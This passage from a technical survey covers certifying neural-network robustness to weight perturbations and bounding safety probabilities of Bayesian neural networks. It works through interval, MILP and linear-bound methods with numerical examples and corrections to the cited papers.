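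The smaller network is an interval neural network (INN). Each edge has an interval of weights and each neuron an interval of biases. To run it, we pick one number from every interval and compute as usual, so a single input has a set of possible outputs. An ordinary network is an INN whose intervals all have zero width. An INN is therefore a network with a weight box, but its intervals here account for the missing neurons rather than for uncertainty in the original weights, which are known exactly.

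The method divides the neurons of each hidden layer into groups and merges each group into one neuron. For the edge between two groups, it takes the smallest and largest weight from any neuron in the first group to any neuron in the second, and multiplies both by the number of neurons in the first group. Each merged neuron's bias interval runs from the smallest bias in its group to the largest.

In their example, two neurons feed the first neuron of the next layer with weights 7 and 10, and the second with weights 8 and 11. The weights range from 7 to 11 and the first group has two neurons, so the merged edge gets twice that range, [14, 22]. Suppose the two neurons output 3 and 5. The original sums, without biases, are 7·3 + 10·5 = 71 and 8·3 + 11·5 = 79. The merged neuron can take the average value 4, which gives sums from 56 to 88, a range that includes both.

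Without the factor of two, the method would be unsound. If an input of 1 passes through two neurons and all the weights are 1, the output is 2, but merging the two neurons into one with weight 1 would give only 1. The proof uses the claim that Σ wᵢvᵢ equals the mean of the n values vᵢ times some number between n·min wᵢ and n·max wᵢ. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state this for all real numbers, which is not quite right. With values 1 and −1 and weights 1 and 0, the sum is 1 but the mean is 0. The claim holds for ReLU outputs, which are never negative, and the method merges no inputs, so the mistake does not affect the method.

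To bound the outputs of the INN, they write it as a MILP. Each neuron v has a variable x_v for its output and a binary variable q_v, which is 1 if the neuron is off. With weight intervals [l_uv, r_uv] and a bias interval [b_v, c_v], the constraints are

Σ_u l_uv x_u + b_v ≤ x_v, 0 ≤ x_v,

x_v ≤ Σ_u r_uv x_u + c_v + M q_v, x_v ≤ M(1 − q_v),

where M is larger than the absolute value of any sum in the network. If q_v = 1, the last constraint forces x_v to zero. If q_v = 0, the output lies between the lower and the upper sum. The weights themselves don't appear as variables, which is possible because no two edges share one. The solver then finds the minimum and maximum of each output.

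These constraints assume that every incoming value is nonnegative, which can fail in the first layer. With a weight in [1, 2], an input of −1 and a bias of 3, the neuron can output anything from 1 to 2. The constraints require the output to be at least 2 and at most 1, or else require 2 ≤ 0, so they have no solution and the solver misses real outputs. When the input is negative, the two ends of the weight interval have to be swapped. This matters for ACAS Xu, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks used in the tests, because its inputs include angles, which can be negative.

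The reported network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, never finished on the full network, but it did on abstractions with 2 to 32 merged neurons. Using more merged neurons tightened the upper bound but steeply increased the solving time. The upper bound also depended heavily on which neurons were merged, varying by a factor of two across 30 random groupings into two groups. Without a result for the full network, we can't tell how much precision merging lost in total. The lower bound was 0 in every run, which is uninformative because the network definition applies ReLU to the outputs as well, so they can't be negative.

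### The largest change that keeps a classification

*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) addresses weight changes caused by rounding and by attacks on stored weights. An earlier attack, fault sneaking, slightly changes the weights of one layer so that the network misclassifies chosen images but still classifies the others as before. For a single input with true class c, Weng and colleagues look for the largest ε such that the network still predicts c whenever each weight changes by at most ε.

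In the main case, only the weights of layer N change. The vector z that arrives at this layer is then known exactly, and each of the layer's sums moves by at most ε‖z‖₁. From there on the weights are fixed again, so linear bound propagation works as it does for a changed input. For a neuron whose sum s lies between l < 0 and u > 0, they use two parallel lines:

(u/(u − l))·s ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ (u/(u − l))·(s − l).

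For a sum between −1 and 3, the lines are 0.75s and 0.75(s + 1). Substituting such lines layer by layer gives lower and upper bounds on each class score, both linear in the changed weights. The minimum of the lower bound over the box is its value at the original weights minus ε‖a‖₁‖z‖₁, where a lists the slopes of the bound with respect to the layer's sums. The certificate holds if the lowest possible score of class c exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. Since the bounds only widen as ε grows, a bisection search finds the largest ε that passes.

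When two layers vary, the method uses the single-layer bound up to the second of them and interval arithmetic from there. A neuron in that layer, with weights W and incoming values within r of the midpoints m, has a sum that deviates from its midpoint by at most

|W|·r + ε‖m‖₁ + ε‖r‖₁.

The printed lower bound adds ε‖m‖₁ where it should subtract it. For example, with a weight of 1, an incoming value of exactly 1 and ε = 0.1, the printed formula gives a lower bound of 1.1, but the sum can be as low as 0.9. The matching upper bound is correct, so this is probably a misprint.

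The certified tolerances for a fully connected network with ten layers show how quickly the bound weakens with depth. Weng and colleagues compare them with the largest weight change that the fault sneaking attack made in the same layer:

| Changed layer | Certified, digits | Attack, digits | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
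| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

Both columns shrink towards the earlier layers. For digits, the certified tolerance falls by a factor of about 4,000 between layers 10 and 7, while the attack's change falls by a factor of less than two, so most of the drop in tolerance probably comes from looser bounds. Weng and colleagues mention this cause too, but they also take the shrinkage as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable. In layer 10 the bound is exact, because no ReLU follows and each class has its own weights. The attack's change is still nine times the certified tolerance there, perhaps because the attack also has to leave the classifications of other images unchanged.

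They then use the tolerances to guide quantisation. For each layer, they compute the certified ε for 100 training images, take a percentile (usually the median), and prevent rounding from moving any weight by more than that value. In an eight-layer network on photographs of house numbers, this constraint raised test accuracy by around 10%. A six-layer network at 6 bits reached 83.4% accuracy with the strictest percentile and 83% with the loosest. Accuracy fell to 76.1% when weights could move by ten times the loosest tolerance.

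The certificates don't apply to the rounded network, however. Each one covers changes to a single layer, whereas rounding changes every layer and the errors compound. The certified tolerances are also far too small for real rounding. At 6 bits, the rounding scheme has 33 levels including zero, so if the weights span a range of length 1, rounding can move a weight by about 0.016. That is thousands of times the 0.000004 certified for layer 7 of a ten-layer house-number network. The gain in accuracy may well be real, but it is an empirical result.

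### Bounding the margin

Weng and colleagues bound the score of each class separately. Changed weights in an earlier layer affect both scores, and the weights that minimize the score of class c may not maximize the score of its rival. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bound the difference between two scores directly, for fully connected networks without biases.

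Suppose each weight in layer N changes by at most ε, and N is not the last layer L. Their theorem states that the lead of class i over class j grows by at most

ε · ‖z‖₁ · R_{N+1} ⋯ R_{L−1} · ‖W_i − W_j‖₁.

Here z is the vector that arrives at layer N, R_k is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron of layer k, and W_i and W_j are the last layer's weights for the two classes. The first two factors limit how far any sum in layer N can move. ReLU never enlarges a change, and each later layer multiplies the largest change by at most R_k. The final factor converts the result into a change in the difference between the two classes' scores. This factor is small when the classes have similar weights, because a change then shifts both scores by similar amounts.

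With ε = 0.01, ‖z‖₁ = 2, one layer in between with R = 3, and a final factor of 4, the true class's lead over a rival changes by at most 0.01 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 0.24. If the lead is larger than that, the rival can't overtake the true class. When the last layer itself changes, the bound is 2ε‖z‖₁, which matches the margin condition of Evans and Tanner.

The formula takes little more computation than one ordinary pass through the network. But it assumes that every neuron passes on the worst possible error, even a neuron that is switched off for the given input, and the product of the R_k can grow exponentially with depth.

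Their second theorem covers changes in all layers and adds up one such term per layer. Because changes in earlier layers alter the vector that reaches each later layer, the theorem uses the outputs of a network in which every weight is ε higher, except in the first layer, where the weights move with the sign of the input. These outputs would be the largest possible if no weights were negative. With a negative weight, a larger incoming value lowers the next sum, so the theorem can fail.

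A small network violates the theorem's bound. The input is 1, two first-layer neurons each have weight 1, and one second-layer neuron receives their outputs with weights 2 and −1, so it outputs 1. The last layer multiplies that output by 1 for class A's score and by 0 for class B's, so A leads by 1. Suppose each weight can change by up to ε = 0.1. Changing the first-layer weights to 1.1 and 0.9 and the second-layer weights to 2.1 and −0.9 gives an output of 2.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.5. With last-layer weights of 1.1 and −0.1, A then leads by 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. The lead has grown by 0.8, but the theorem's bound is 0.3 + 0.22 + 0.264 = 0.784. Using interval bounds for the layer outputs would fix the theorem. In this example, they raise the last term to 0.3 and the total to 0.82.

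The formula for the general layer term also mistakenly uses the largest sum of weights out of a neuron. It should use the largest sum into a neuron, as the single-layer theorem does. In the example, this mistake would lower the first term from 0.3 to 0.2. Neither problem affects the single-layer theorem.

Tsai and colleagues added the multi-layer bound to the usual classification loss as a training penalty, which can be useful even if the bound isn't valid. They also penalized the largest row and column sums of each layer. They trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits with ε = 0.01, then attacked it with a 200-step gradient search for harmful weights. Averaged over the attack sizes they tried, the best network kept about twice the accuracy of a normally trained one. Its accuracy also fell only a third as much as the normal network's when they rounded the weights to 2 bits. Since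 a gradient search can miss the worst weights, the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than they measured.

### Certifying a flat loss

Both of these methods need a new derivation for each type of network. Xu, Shi and colleagues automated the derivation in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). They represent the computation as a graph whose nodes are inputs, weights and operations. Starting from the output, the algorithm replaces each operation with linear lower and upper bounds in terms of its inputs, until only the original inputs and weights remain. The user chooses which of these are uncertain.

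An uncertain weight w that multiplies an uncertain value x needs a linear bound on a product. If w is at least l_w and x is at least l_x, then (w − l_w)(x − l_x) is never negative, and therefore

wx ≥ l_x·w + l_w·x − l_w·l_x.

The right side is linear in w and x, and the same method with the other interval endpoints gives upper bounds. Working backwards from the output also saves memory, because the algorithm stores coefficients for only a few outputs, while a forward version would store a coefficient for every uncertain weight at every neuron.

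Xu and colleagues used this to study an old hypothesis, that networks generalise better if training ends in a flat region, where small weight changes barely affect the loss. For trained weights θ, they certify a number C such that

loss(θ + Δ) ≤ loss(θ) + C

for every permitted change Δ. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. In the comparison between networks, each layer's weights may move by up to 1% of that layer's Euclidean norm. This set is a ball instead of a box, and because its size is relative, rescaling the layers as described earlier makes no difference to it.

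For a three-layer network trained on a tenth of the handwritten digits, C ranged from 2.79 to 4.55, depending on the batch size. Training to minimise the certified loss reduced C to 0.97–1.83. On small pictures of clothing, also with a tenth of the data, the same training reduced C from 7.89–9.60 to 1.81–2.49.

A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, so the certificates for the normally trained networks allow a loss worse than blind guessing. These networks may be less sensitive than the certificates suggest, because the bound may be loose for networks that weren't trained against it. Gowal and colleagues found that training against the IBP bound tends to tighten it. The bound also uses the worst weights for each image separately, whereas a real change to the weights is the same for all images.

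A small C also doesn't guarantee that classifications stay the same. For a single image, the correct class is certain to score highest only while the loss stays below ln 2, about 0.69. Xu and colleagues found that the networks they trained for flatness tended to have better test accuracy, especially with very large batches, but they say they can't rule out side effects of the training objective.

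### Coverage and later methods

The four guarantees differ in what they allow to vary:

| Work | Weights that vary | Input | What the bound limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal | All layers, in a box | A region given by linear constraints | The range of each output |
| Weng and colleagues | One or two layers, in a box | Fixed | The score of each class |
| Tsai and colleagues | One layer, in a box (the extension to more layers fails as stated) | Fixed | The lead of one class over another |
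| Xu and colleagues, flatness test | All layers, each in a ball | Fixed training images | The increase in the loss |

The software of Xu and colleagues can also treat inputs and weights as uncertain together, although their flatness test doesn't do so. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) lets the inputs, weights and biases all vary, and compares two ways of bounding the outputs. ESIP propagates symbolic expressions with error terms, much like linear bound propagation. Mixed monotonicity uses bounds on the partial derivatives. If an output can only rise as a weight increases, for example, the ends of that weight's interval give the output's extremes. ESIP often does better when only the inputs vary, but Meyer found that mixed monotonicity was more precise and needed less time and memory with uncertain weights and biases, so a verifier's performance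 on input robustness is a poor guide to how well it handles weights.

Exact methods still work only on small networks. Gurobi could not finish on a network with 300 hidden neurons, even with fixed weights. Approximate methods can handle larger networks, but only when the weight intervals are narrow, as in the NNV3 tests.

### Intervals without probabilities

One other group did use weight intervals to express uncertainty. Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*, took trained networks that remove noise from photographs or reconstruct CT scans, and replaced the weights in the last 8 or 12 layers with intervals. They then trained the ends of the intervals so that the output interval at each pixel would usually contain the correct value while staying as narrow as possible. They used the width of the output interval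 as an uncertainty score.

When adversarial noise was added to the photographs, the change in this score had a 0.77 correlation with the change in the output image. The correlation was 0.20 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.81 for a network trained to predict its own variance. The intervals contain the outputs of all networks in the box, but they are not guaranteed to contain the correct pixel values. Wide intervals are a useful warning, but the reconstruction can still be wrong where they are narrow.

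None of these methods gives a probability, because an interval doesn't specify how likely the weights inside it are. Given a posterior, though, the mass of a certified box is a lower bound on P_safe, and Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues based their 2020 method for BNNs on this fact. The tolerances above would give useful bounds only if the posterior were very narrow. For example, Weng and colleagues certified a tolerance of 0.0083 for the last layer on digits. If that layer had 1,000 weights with independent Gaussian posteriors and all other weights were known exactly, the box would hold half the posterior mass only if the standard deviations were about 0.0024 or less. With the tolerance of 0.000002 for layer 7, they would have to be thousands of times smaller.

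## From sampling to certified weight boxes in Bayesian networks, 2019 and 2020

The most direct way to estimate how often a BNN gives a safe network is to draw some networks and count the safe ones. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) does this with a stated margin of error. A year later, four of the same six authors published a method that proves a lower bound on P_safe instead of estimating it. Both methods draw weights from the posterior, but they use the draws for different purposes.

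### Counting safe networks

Each draw fixes the weights, so an ordinary verifier can check the resulting network on the whole input region T. The network passes with probability P_safe, like a biased coin that lands heads. If k of n independently drawn networks pass, then k/n is an estimate of P_safe. The chance that this estimate is off by more than θ is at most γ if

n ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2θ²).

Cardelli and colleagues call this a Chernoff bound, though most textbooks call this form Hoeffding's inequality. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, θ and γ are both 0.05. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.689, and dividing it by 0.005 gives 737.8, so 738 draws are enough. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so a BNN with four million weights needs the same 738 draws as one with two, although each check takes longer.

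Increasing precision requires many more samples than increasing confidence. Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the count to 18,445, but reducing γ from 0.05 to one in a million raises it only to 2,902.

Cardelli and colleagues estimate two probabilities that differ slightly from P_safe. The first is the probability that a network's class probabilities at some input in T differ by more than δ from its class probabilities at the test input. A network that gives the same wrong answer throughout T therefore counts as robust. The second concerns the class itself, which they draw at random according to the BNN's class probabilities. This includes uncertainty about the labels as well as the weights, so the BNN scores badly wherever it gives several classes similar probabilities.

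Since every draw needs a full verification, the algorithm stops early when it can. An inequality due to Massart requires fewer draws when the true probability is near 0 or 1. Because that probability is unknown, the algorithm instead uses a confidence interval for it, which it recomputes after each draw. In all the experiments θ and γ are 0.075, for which the fixed count is 292 draws. At most 181 are needed if the interval lies entirely above 0.9, and at most 171 if it lies entirely below 0.1.

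The inequality as stated applies to a fixed number of draws, but the algorithm checks its condition after every draw and stops the first time it holds. Stopping this way can make errors more frequent than the nominal rate. Fixing 292 draws in advance avoids this issue.

The first experiment used a network with 512 hidden neurons to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. Cardelli and colleagues trained three versions, using HMC, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. They then varied a small part of each of two images, because the verifier could not handle all the pixels. Under HMC and variational inference, the estimated robustness fell smoothly as T grew. Under dropout it fell abruptly from 1 to 0, almost as if the BNN were a single deterministic network. The three versions had similar accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Cardelli and colleagues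 suspect that dropout underestimates the uncertainty.

For all ten digits, and for a convolutional network with 4.3 million parameters that distinguished two traffic signs, they replaced the verifier with gradient attacks, which took about 120 seconds per digit image. The statistical guarantee then covers only the probability that the attack used fails, which can be higher than the probability that the network is robust.

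### Limits of the count

The confidence level applies to each estimate separately. With γ = 0.05 and 100 test images, up to five estimates may be off by more than θ on average. Setting γ to 0.0005 for each image gives 95% confidence in all 100 estimates at once and takes 1,659 draws per image.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, distinguish sound algorithms from "probably sound" ones, whose proofs are valid only with a chosen probability. They prefer bounds that hold with certainty for critical uses such as medicine and flight. This is reasonable, but the risk that a probably sound proof is invalid can be very small, as the count of 2,902 shows. For a BNN, a one-in-a-million chance of a misleading sample probably matters less than the gap between the approximate posterior and the true one.

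Rare failures are a more serious problem. If all 738 sampled networks pass, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.41% of networks are unsafe. For n sampled networks that all pass, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that fewer than one network in a million is unsafe takes about three million successful verifications.

The count also doesn't identify the safe weights. After 738 passes we know about those 738 networks, but a system that draws a new network must still verify it to determine whether it is safe. A certified region of weights would guarantee the safety of every network inside it.

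Existing methods for random inputs cannot easily provide such regions. Boetius and colleagues bound probabilities over a network's inputs by splitting the input space into boxes, bounding each box, and splitting it further where necessary. On an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, this took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier sound method. But they restrict the method to deterministic networks, because a network typically has vastly more parameters than inputs. Halving the range of each of ten inputs gives 1,024 boxes, whereas halving the range of each of a million weights gives 2 to the power of a million.

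### Smoothing a random predictor

Statistical work on random predictors has continued. One approach, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to the input, runs the predictor many times and averages the outputs. A small change to the input hardly alters the distribution of noisy inputs, so it can't alter the distribution of outputs much either. If the noisy output falls in some set with probability p at the original input, then at any input within Euclidean distance r it does so with probability at least

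Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise. With p = 0.99 and r = σ/2, this is about 0.966.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to predictors with random parameters, which include BNNs. Averaging works badly when the plausible outputs form separate groups. If another car will either turn left or wait, the average of the two is a path that no driver would take. The method therefore groups the outputs into clusters, discards the extreme values in each and averages the rest. It then picks one cluster's average at random, with probability proportional to the cluster's size. The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that this output lies in a given union of boxes, one per chosen cluster, whenever the input moves by at most r. The method uses samples to bound the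 probabilities it needs, such as p, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence.

In a driving-simulator test with 200 inputs, a car went ahead if the predictor gave a probability above 95% that the other driver would stay. The method led to a risky decision, with both cars going, in 2.5% of cases, compared with 7.5% for plain averaging and 16.5% for averaging with the extremes removed. The clusters kept the less likely behaviour visible, which made the car more cautious. Neither of the two main tests used a BNN. This one used a normalizing flow, another kind of random model, and the other used a controller for a small aircraft.

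Such a certificate can't replace a bound on P_safe because it applies to the smoothed predictor, not the original one, and because it bounds the probability of a good output at each changed input separately. P_safe is the probability that a single drawn network is safe at all of those inputs. As the earlier example of ten networks showed, the first probability can be high when the second is zero.

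### The probability of the safe weights

The 2020 method of Wicker and colleagues begins with the set of all weight vectors that give a safe network:

H = {w : f_w(x) lies in S for all x in T}.

The maximal safe set of weights, H, contains exactly the weight vectors that give a safe network, so the probability of drawing a safe network, P_safe, equals the posterior mass of H. This turns a question about random functions into an integral over weight space. But H can have a curved boundary and consist of several separate pieces, and describing it exactly is infeasible for a network of useful size.

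A lower bound requires only part of H. If the weight boxes B₁, …, B_M contain only safe networks and don't overlap, then

P_safe ≥ P(B₁) + … + P(B_M).

For independent Gaussians, each term comes from the box-mass formula given earlier. For a network with a million weights, this takes a million simple calculations per box instead of an integral in a million dimensions.

Wicker and colleagues also use P_safe to derive a lower bound on the BNN's mean output. Their proof uses Markov's inequality, which requires nonnegative outputs, but their statement of the bound omits this condition.

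The remaining step is to prove that a candidate box contains only safe networks. This is the worst-case problem from the previous section, with the inputs and all the weights varying together. Wicker and colleagues give two ways to bound the outputs.

### Interval bounds with uncertain weights

In ordinary IBP, each weight is a known number that multiplies an interval. Here the weight has an interval too. For any fixed weight, the product is a straight line in the incoming value, so its extremes lie at the ends of that value's interval. The same is true with the roles reversed. The smallest and largest products therefore lie among the four corners:

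l_w·l_z, l_w·u_z, u_w·l_z and u_w·u_z.

For a weight in [−1, 2] and a value in [1, 3], the products at the corners are −1, −3, 2 and 6, so the product lies in [−3, 6]. The formula |W|r + D|c| + Dr from earlier gives the wider interval [−4, 6], because it adds three errors that cannot all lower the product by their full amounts at once.

The method computes each neuron's lower bound by adding the smallest products and the lower end of the bias, and its upper bound by adding the largest products and the upper end of the bias. The rest works as in ordinary IBP, and the final interval for each output holds for all inputs in T and all weights in the box.

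Wicker and colleagues get a tighter bound at the last layer by combining the safety inequalities with that layer's weights before multiplying by the incoming values. Suppose that one neuron with a value in [1, 2] feeds two class scores, with a weight in [1.9, 2.1] for the true class and in [0.9, 1.1] for its rival. Bounding the scores separately gives at least 1.9 for the true class and at most 2.2 for the rival, which doesn't prove that the true class scores higher. But the true class's weight exceeds the rival's by at least 0.8, and the neuron's value is at least 1, so the true class leads by at least 0.8.

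### Linear bounds with uncertain weights

LBP keeps track of how the outputs depend on the inputs and weights. To bound a product from below, Wicker and colleagues use the same inequality as Xu and colleagues. The matching upper bound is

wz ≤ u_w·z + l_z·w − u_w·l_z,

which holds because (u_w − w)(z − l_z) is never negative. Both are among McCormick's inequalities from 1976.

In the first layer, z is an input coordinate, so adding the terms bounds each neuron's sum by linear functions of the inputs and the first-layer weights. The smallest and largest values of these functions give an interval for the sum. Over that interval, the method bounds the activation between two straight lines and substitutes the sum's bounds into them, much as Weng and colleagues did. The next layer multiplies the neuron's output by another uncertain weight, so the method applies McCormick's inequalities again and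 adds terms for the new weights. The final bound is linear in every input and weight, so it reaches its minimum over the box with each input and weight at an end of its interval.

A network with two hidden neurons illustrates the gain. Let h₁ = ReLU(w₁x), h₂ = ReLU(w₂x) and y = h₁ − h₂, with x in [1, 2] and both weights in [0.9, 1.1]. IBP puts both neurons in [0.9, 2.2] and concludes that y is at least −1.3. LBP gives

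h₁ ≥ 0.9x + w₁ − 0.9 and h₂ ≤ 1.1x + w₂ − 1.1,

and therefore

y ≥ −0.2x + w₁ − w₂ + 0.2.

The minimum is −0.4, at x = 2, w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 1.1, which is also the true minimum. IBP again does not account for both neurons receiving the same x.

LBP is not always tighter, though. If a weight and an input both range over [−1, 1], their product also lies in [−1, 1], but the linear upper bound is z − w + 1, which reaches 3 at z = 1 and w = −1. This looseness arises when the incoming value can be negative, and it is small if the weight interval is narrow. A verifier can compute both bounds for each neuron and keep the tighter one.

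Wicker and colleagues give the computational complexity of checking one box as O(Knm) for IBP and O(K²nm) for LBP, where K is the number of hidden layers and n × m is the size of the largest weight matrix. LBP should therefore become slower relative to IBP as networks get deeper.

### The algorithm

The user chooses a number of draws N and a margin γ (unrelated to the error probability above). The algorithm then works as follows.

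1. Start with an empty list of safe boxes.
2. Draw a weight vector w′ from the posterior.
3. Build a box around it by extending each weight in both directions by γ times its posterior variance.
4. Bound the network's outputs over the input region T and this box, with IBP or LBP.
5. If the bounds satisfy all the safety inequalities, add the box to the list. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been N draws.
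7. Merge overlapping boxes, so that none of the probability counts twice.
8. Add up the masses of the remaining boxes and return the total.

The draws here only determine which boxes to check. Because each box has its own proof, the result is a valid lower bound however the candidate boxes are chosen, as Wicker and colleagues point out. An unlucky set of draws gives a low bound, perhaps zero. A low result doesn't mean that the BNN is unsafe, since the box may also have been too large or the bounds too loose.

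A larger margin gives a box that holds more probability but is more likely to contain an unsafe network or to have bounds too loose for a proof.

As printed, step 3 oddly uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, so rescaling the network changes how much probability a box holds. With γ = 1, an interval centred on a weight's mean holds 0.08 of that weight's mass if the standard deviation is 0.1, but 0.68 if rescaling makes it 1. Margins proportional to the standard deviation would avoid this.

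When step 8 needs sampling, as with HMC or dropout, the final number is again a statistical estimate. It is much easier to obtain than Cardelli and colleagues' estimate because each sample requires only checking whether its weights lie in a certified box, not a new verification.

### Two weights by hand

Batten and colleagues give a two-weight example that is small enough to run the algorithm by hand. Both weights are standard normal, and y = ReLU(w₂·ReLU(w₁x)) must not exceed 1 at x = 1.

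Its exact P_safe of about 0.948 comes from a single integral. The network can be unsafe only if w₁ is positive. If w₁ = t, it is unsafe when w₂ exceeds 1/t, which has probability 1 − Φ(1/t). This is 0.023 for t = 0.5, 0.159 for t = 1 and 0.309 for t = 2. Averaging over all positive t gives

∫₀^∞ φ(t)[1 − Φ(1/t)] dt ≈ 0.052,

where φ is the standard normal density, and subtracting this from 1 gives P_safe.

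With γ = 1 and the first box centred at the mean, both weights range over [−1, 1]. The first sum lies in [−1, 1], and ReLU reduces this to [0, 1]. At its four corners, the second product is 0, −1, 0 and 1, so the output is at most 1 and IBP certifies the box. LBP also certifies it. It bounds the hidden neuron above by 0.5w₁ + 0.5, and McCormick's upper bound on the second product is the hidden neuron's value, which is at most 1. The mass of the box is 0.6827² ≈ 0.466, as before.

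Suppose the next draw is (0.5, −1), whose box is [−0.5, 1.5] × [−2, 0]. The second weight is never positive, so the output is always zero and the box passes. Its mass is 0.298, but 0.182 of this lies in the first box, so the certified total rises only to 0.582.

A draw of (0.8, 0.9) gives a safe network with output 0.72. But its box contains the point (1.8, 1.9), where the output is 3.42, so the algorithm discards the box. With a margin of 0.1, the box would pass because its largest output would be 0.9, but it would contain only 0.003 of the probability.

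A further draw of (−1, 0.5) gives a third safe box, the mirror image of the second. Because the boxes overlap, adding their three masses gives 1.062, more than the total probability of all networks, although the boxes together hold only 0.699.

Step 7 is supposed to prevent this, but the paper says only that the algorithm merges overlapping boxes one dimension at a time. Replacing the first two boxes with the smallest box that contains both would be unsound, because that box includes (1.5, 1), where the output is 1.5. A sound algorithm can drop one of the two boxes, verify the merged box as a new candidate, or cut the overlap out of one box, which leaves at most 2n smaller boxes for n weights.

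With two weights, more and smaller boxes could bring the total as close to 0.948 as we like. Three boxes give 0.699, while an estimate from 738 random draws is within 0.05 of 0.948 with at least 95% probability. The certified bound is weaker here, but it doesn't depend on a random sample.

### The tests of 2020

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a regression problem, aircraft collision avoidance and handwritten digits. Batten and colleagues later reported that the released code overstated the probabilities, so the tests are better evidence of the method's running time than of how much probability it can certify.

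The regression data were 50 noisy points around the curve y = x³, with x between −4 and 4, and the BNN had 128 hidden neurons. In the main example, the output had to stay within [−5, 5] for every input in [−0.2, 0.2]. Wicker and colleagues moved boxes of several sizes along the curve and used LBP to bound the probability that a sampled network would stay inside each one. The bounds were higher where the curve was flat and lower for wider input ranges. The paper says the bounds also fell as the permitted output range grew. This must be a mistake, because a network that stays within the narrower range also stays within the wider one.

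The collision-avoidance network takes four numbers that describe an encounter between two aircraft and scores nine possible instructions to the pilot. Wicker and colleagues trained a BNN with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on about five million entries and reached a test accuracy of 91%. They checked four properties. Two hold if a particular instruction, either to descend or to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, scores highest throughout a region of inputs, and the other two hold if it never scores highest there.

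The last two properties don't directly fit the method's definition of a safe set, which uses linear inequalities that must all hold at once. These properties only require that at least one of the other eight instructions score higher than the given one. One way to handle this is to prove that a specific other instruction always scores higher.

For the first two properties, the input region consists of three separate boxes. Wicker and colleagues suggest bounding P_safe for each box and combining the results with the union bound. Three bounds of 0.99 would then give 0.97. Accepting a weight box only if it passes on all three input boxes would avoid this loss.

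The running times show what LBP's precision costs:

| Properties | Draws | IBP | LBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction to descend scores highest | 10,500 | 136 s | 723 s |
| The instruction to climb scores highest | 9,000 | 117 s | 628 s |
| The instruction to descend never scores highest | 2,000 | 26 s | 139 s |
| The instruction to climb never scores highest | 2,000 | 26 s | 148 s |

IBP took about 13 milliseconds per draw and LBP about 70, roughly five times as long. The network has only one hidden layer, and this ratio should be larger for deeper networks. Wicker and colleagues found that LBP gave slightly higher bounds than IBP on the first two properties and the same bounds to four decimal places on the other two.

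For handwritten digits, they used IBP on BNNs with one or two hidden layers, the largest with more than a million parameters, and ran the computation in 25 parallel threads. The safety condition required the predicted class to outscore each of the others. As printed, it also requires that class's own score to be positive. This extra requirement serves no purpose, since adding the same constant to all the scores can change whether it holds without changing the BNN's predictions. The method remains sound because the extra requirement can only lower the certified bound.

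They compared the bounds, averaged over 100 test images, with estimates from 500 drawn networks per BNN. By the formula above, 500 draws estimate the value for a single image to within about 0.06 at 95% confidence. This is accurate enough to reveal a very loose bound but not to measure a small gap on one image.

The input regions were small. Each pixel could change by up to 0.025 in the networks with one hidden layer and by up to 0.001 in those with two. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring grey levels in these images are about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.001 is too small to turn one stored image into another. The two-layer tests therefore examined almost entirely the effect of uncertainty in the weights.

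## Certifying the averaged prediction, 2021 to 2024

P_safe describes a single network drawn from the posterior. But a BNN normally averages the predictions of many networks, so its decision can still be safe even if a few of the networks are unsafe.

Two equally likely networks that each fail at a single, different input in T are enough to show the gap. At either of these inputs, a drawn network is safe with probability 0.5, but P_safe is 0. In symbols, the general rule mentioned earlier is

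P_safe ≤ min over x in T of Prob_w[f_w(x) lies in S].

*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) uses this inequality to argue that P_safe is a stricter requirement than a user of the averaged prediction needs. However, the right side doesn't determine the averaged decision either, because that decision also depends on how confident the networks are. Suppose there are two classes, and at every input where some networks fail, a drawn network is safe with probability 0.5. Each network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 where it is safe. If it gives 0.4 where it fails, the average at those inputs is 0.65 and the BNN decides correctly on all of T. If it gives 0.05 instead, the average is 0.475 and the decision there is wrong.

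A lower bound on P_safe also gives a lower bound on the averaged prediction if the definition of safety requires a minimum confidence. If every safe network gives the true class a probability of at least t throughout T, the average probability of that class is at least t·P_safe. With t = 0.6 and P_safe = 0.9, this is 0.54, which guarantees the correct choice between two classes. If safety only requires the true class to score highest, t can be barely above 0.5, and even P_safe = 0.99 may not guarantee the correct choice.

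### Lagrange multipliers that are functions

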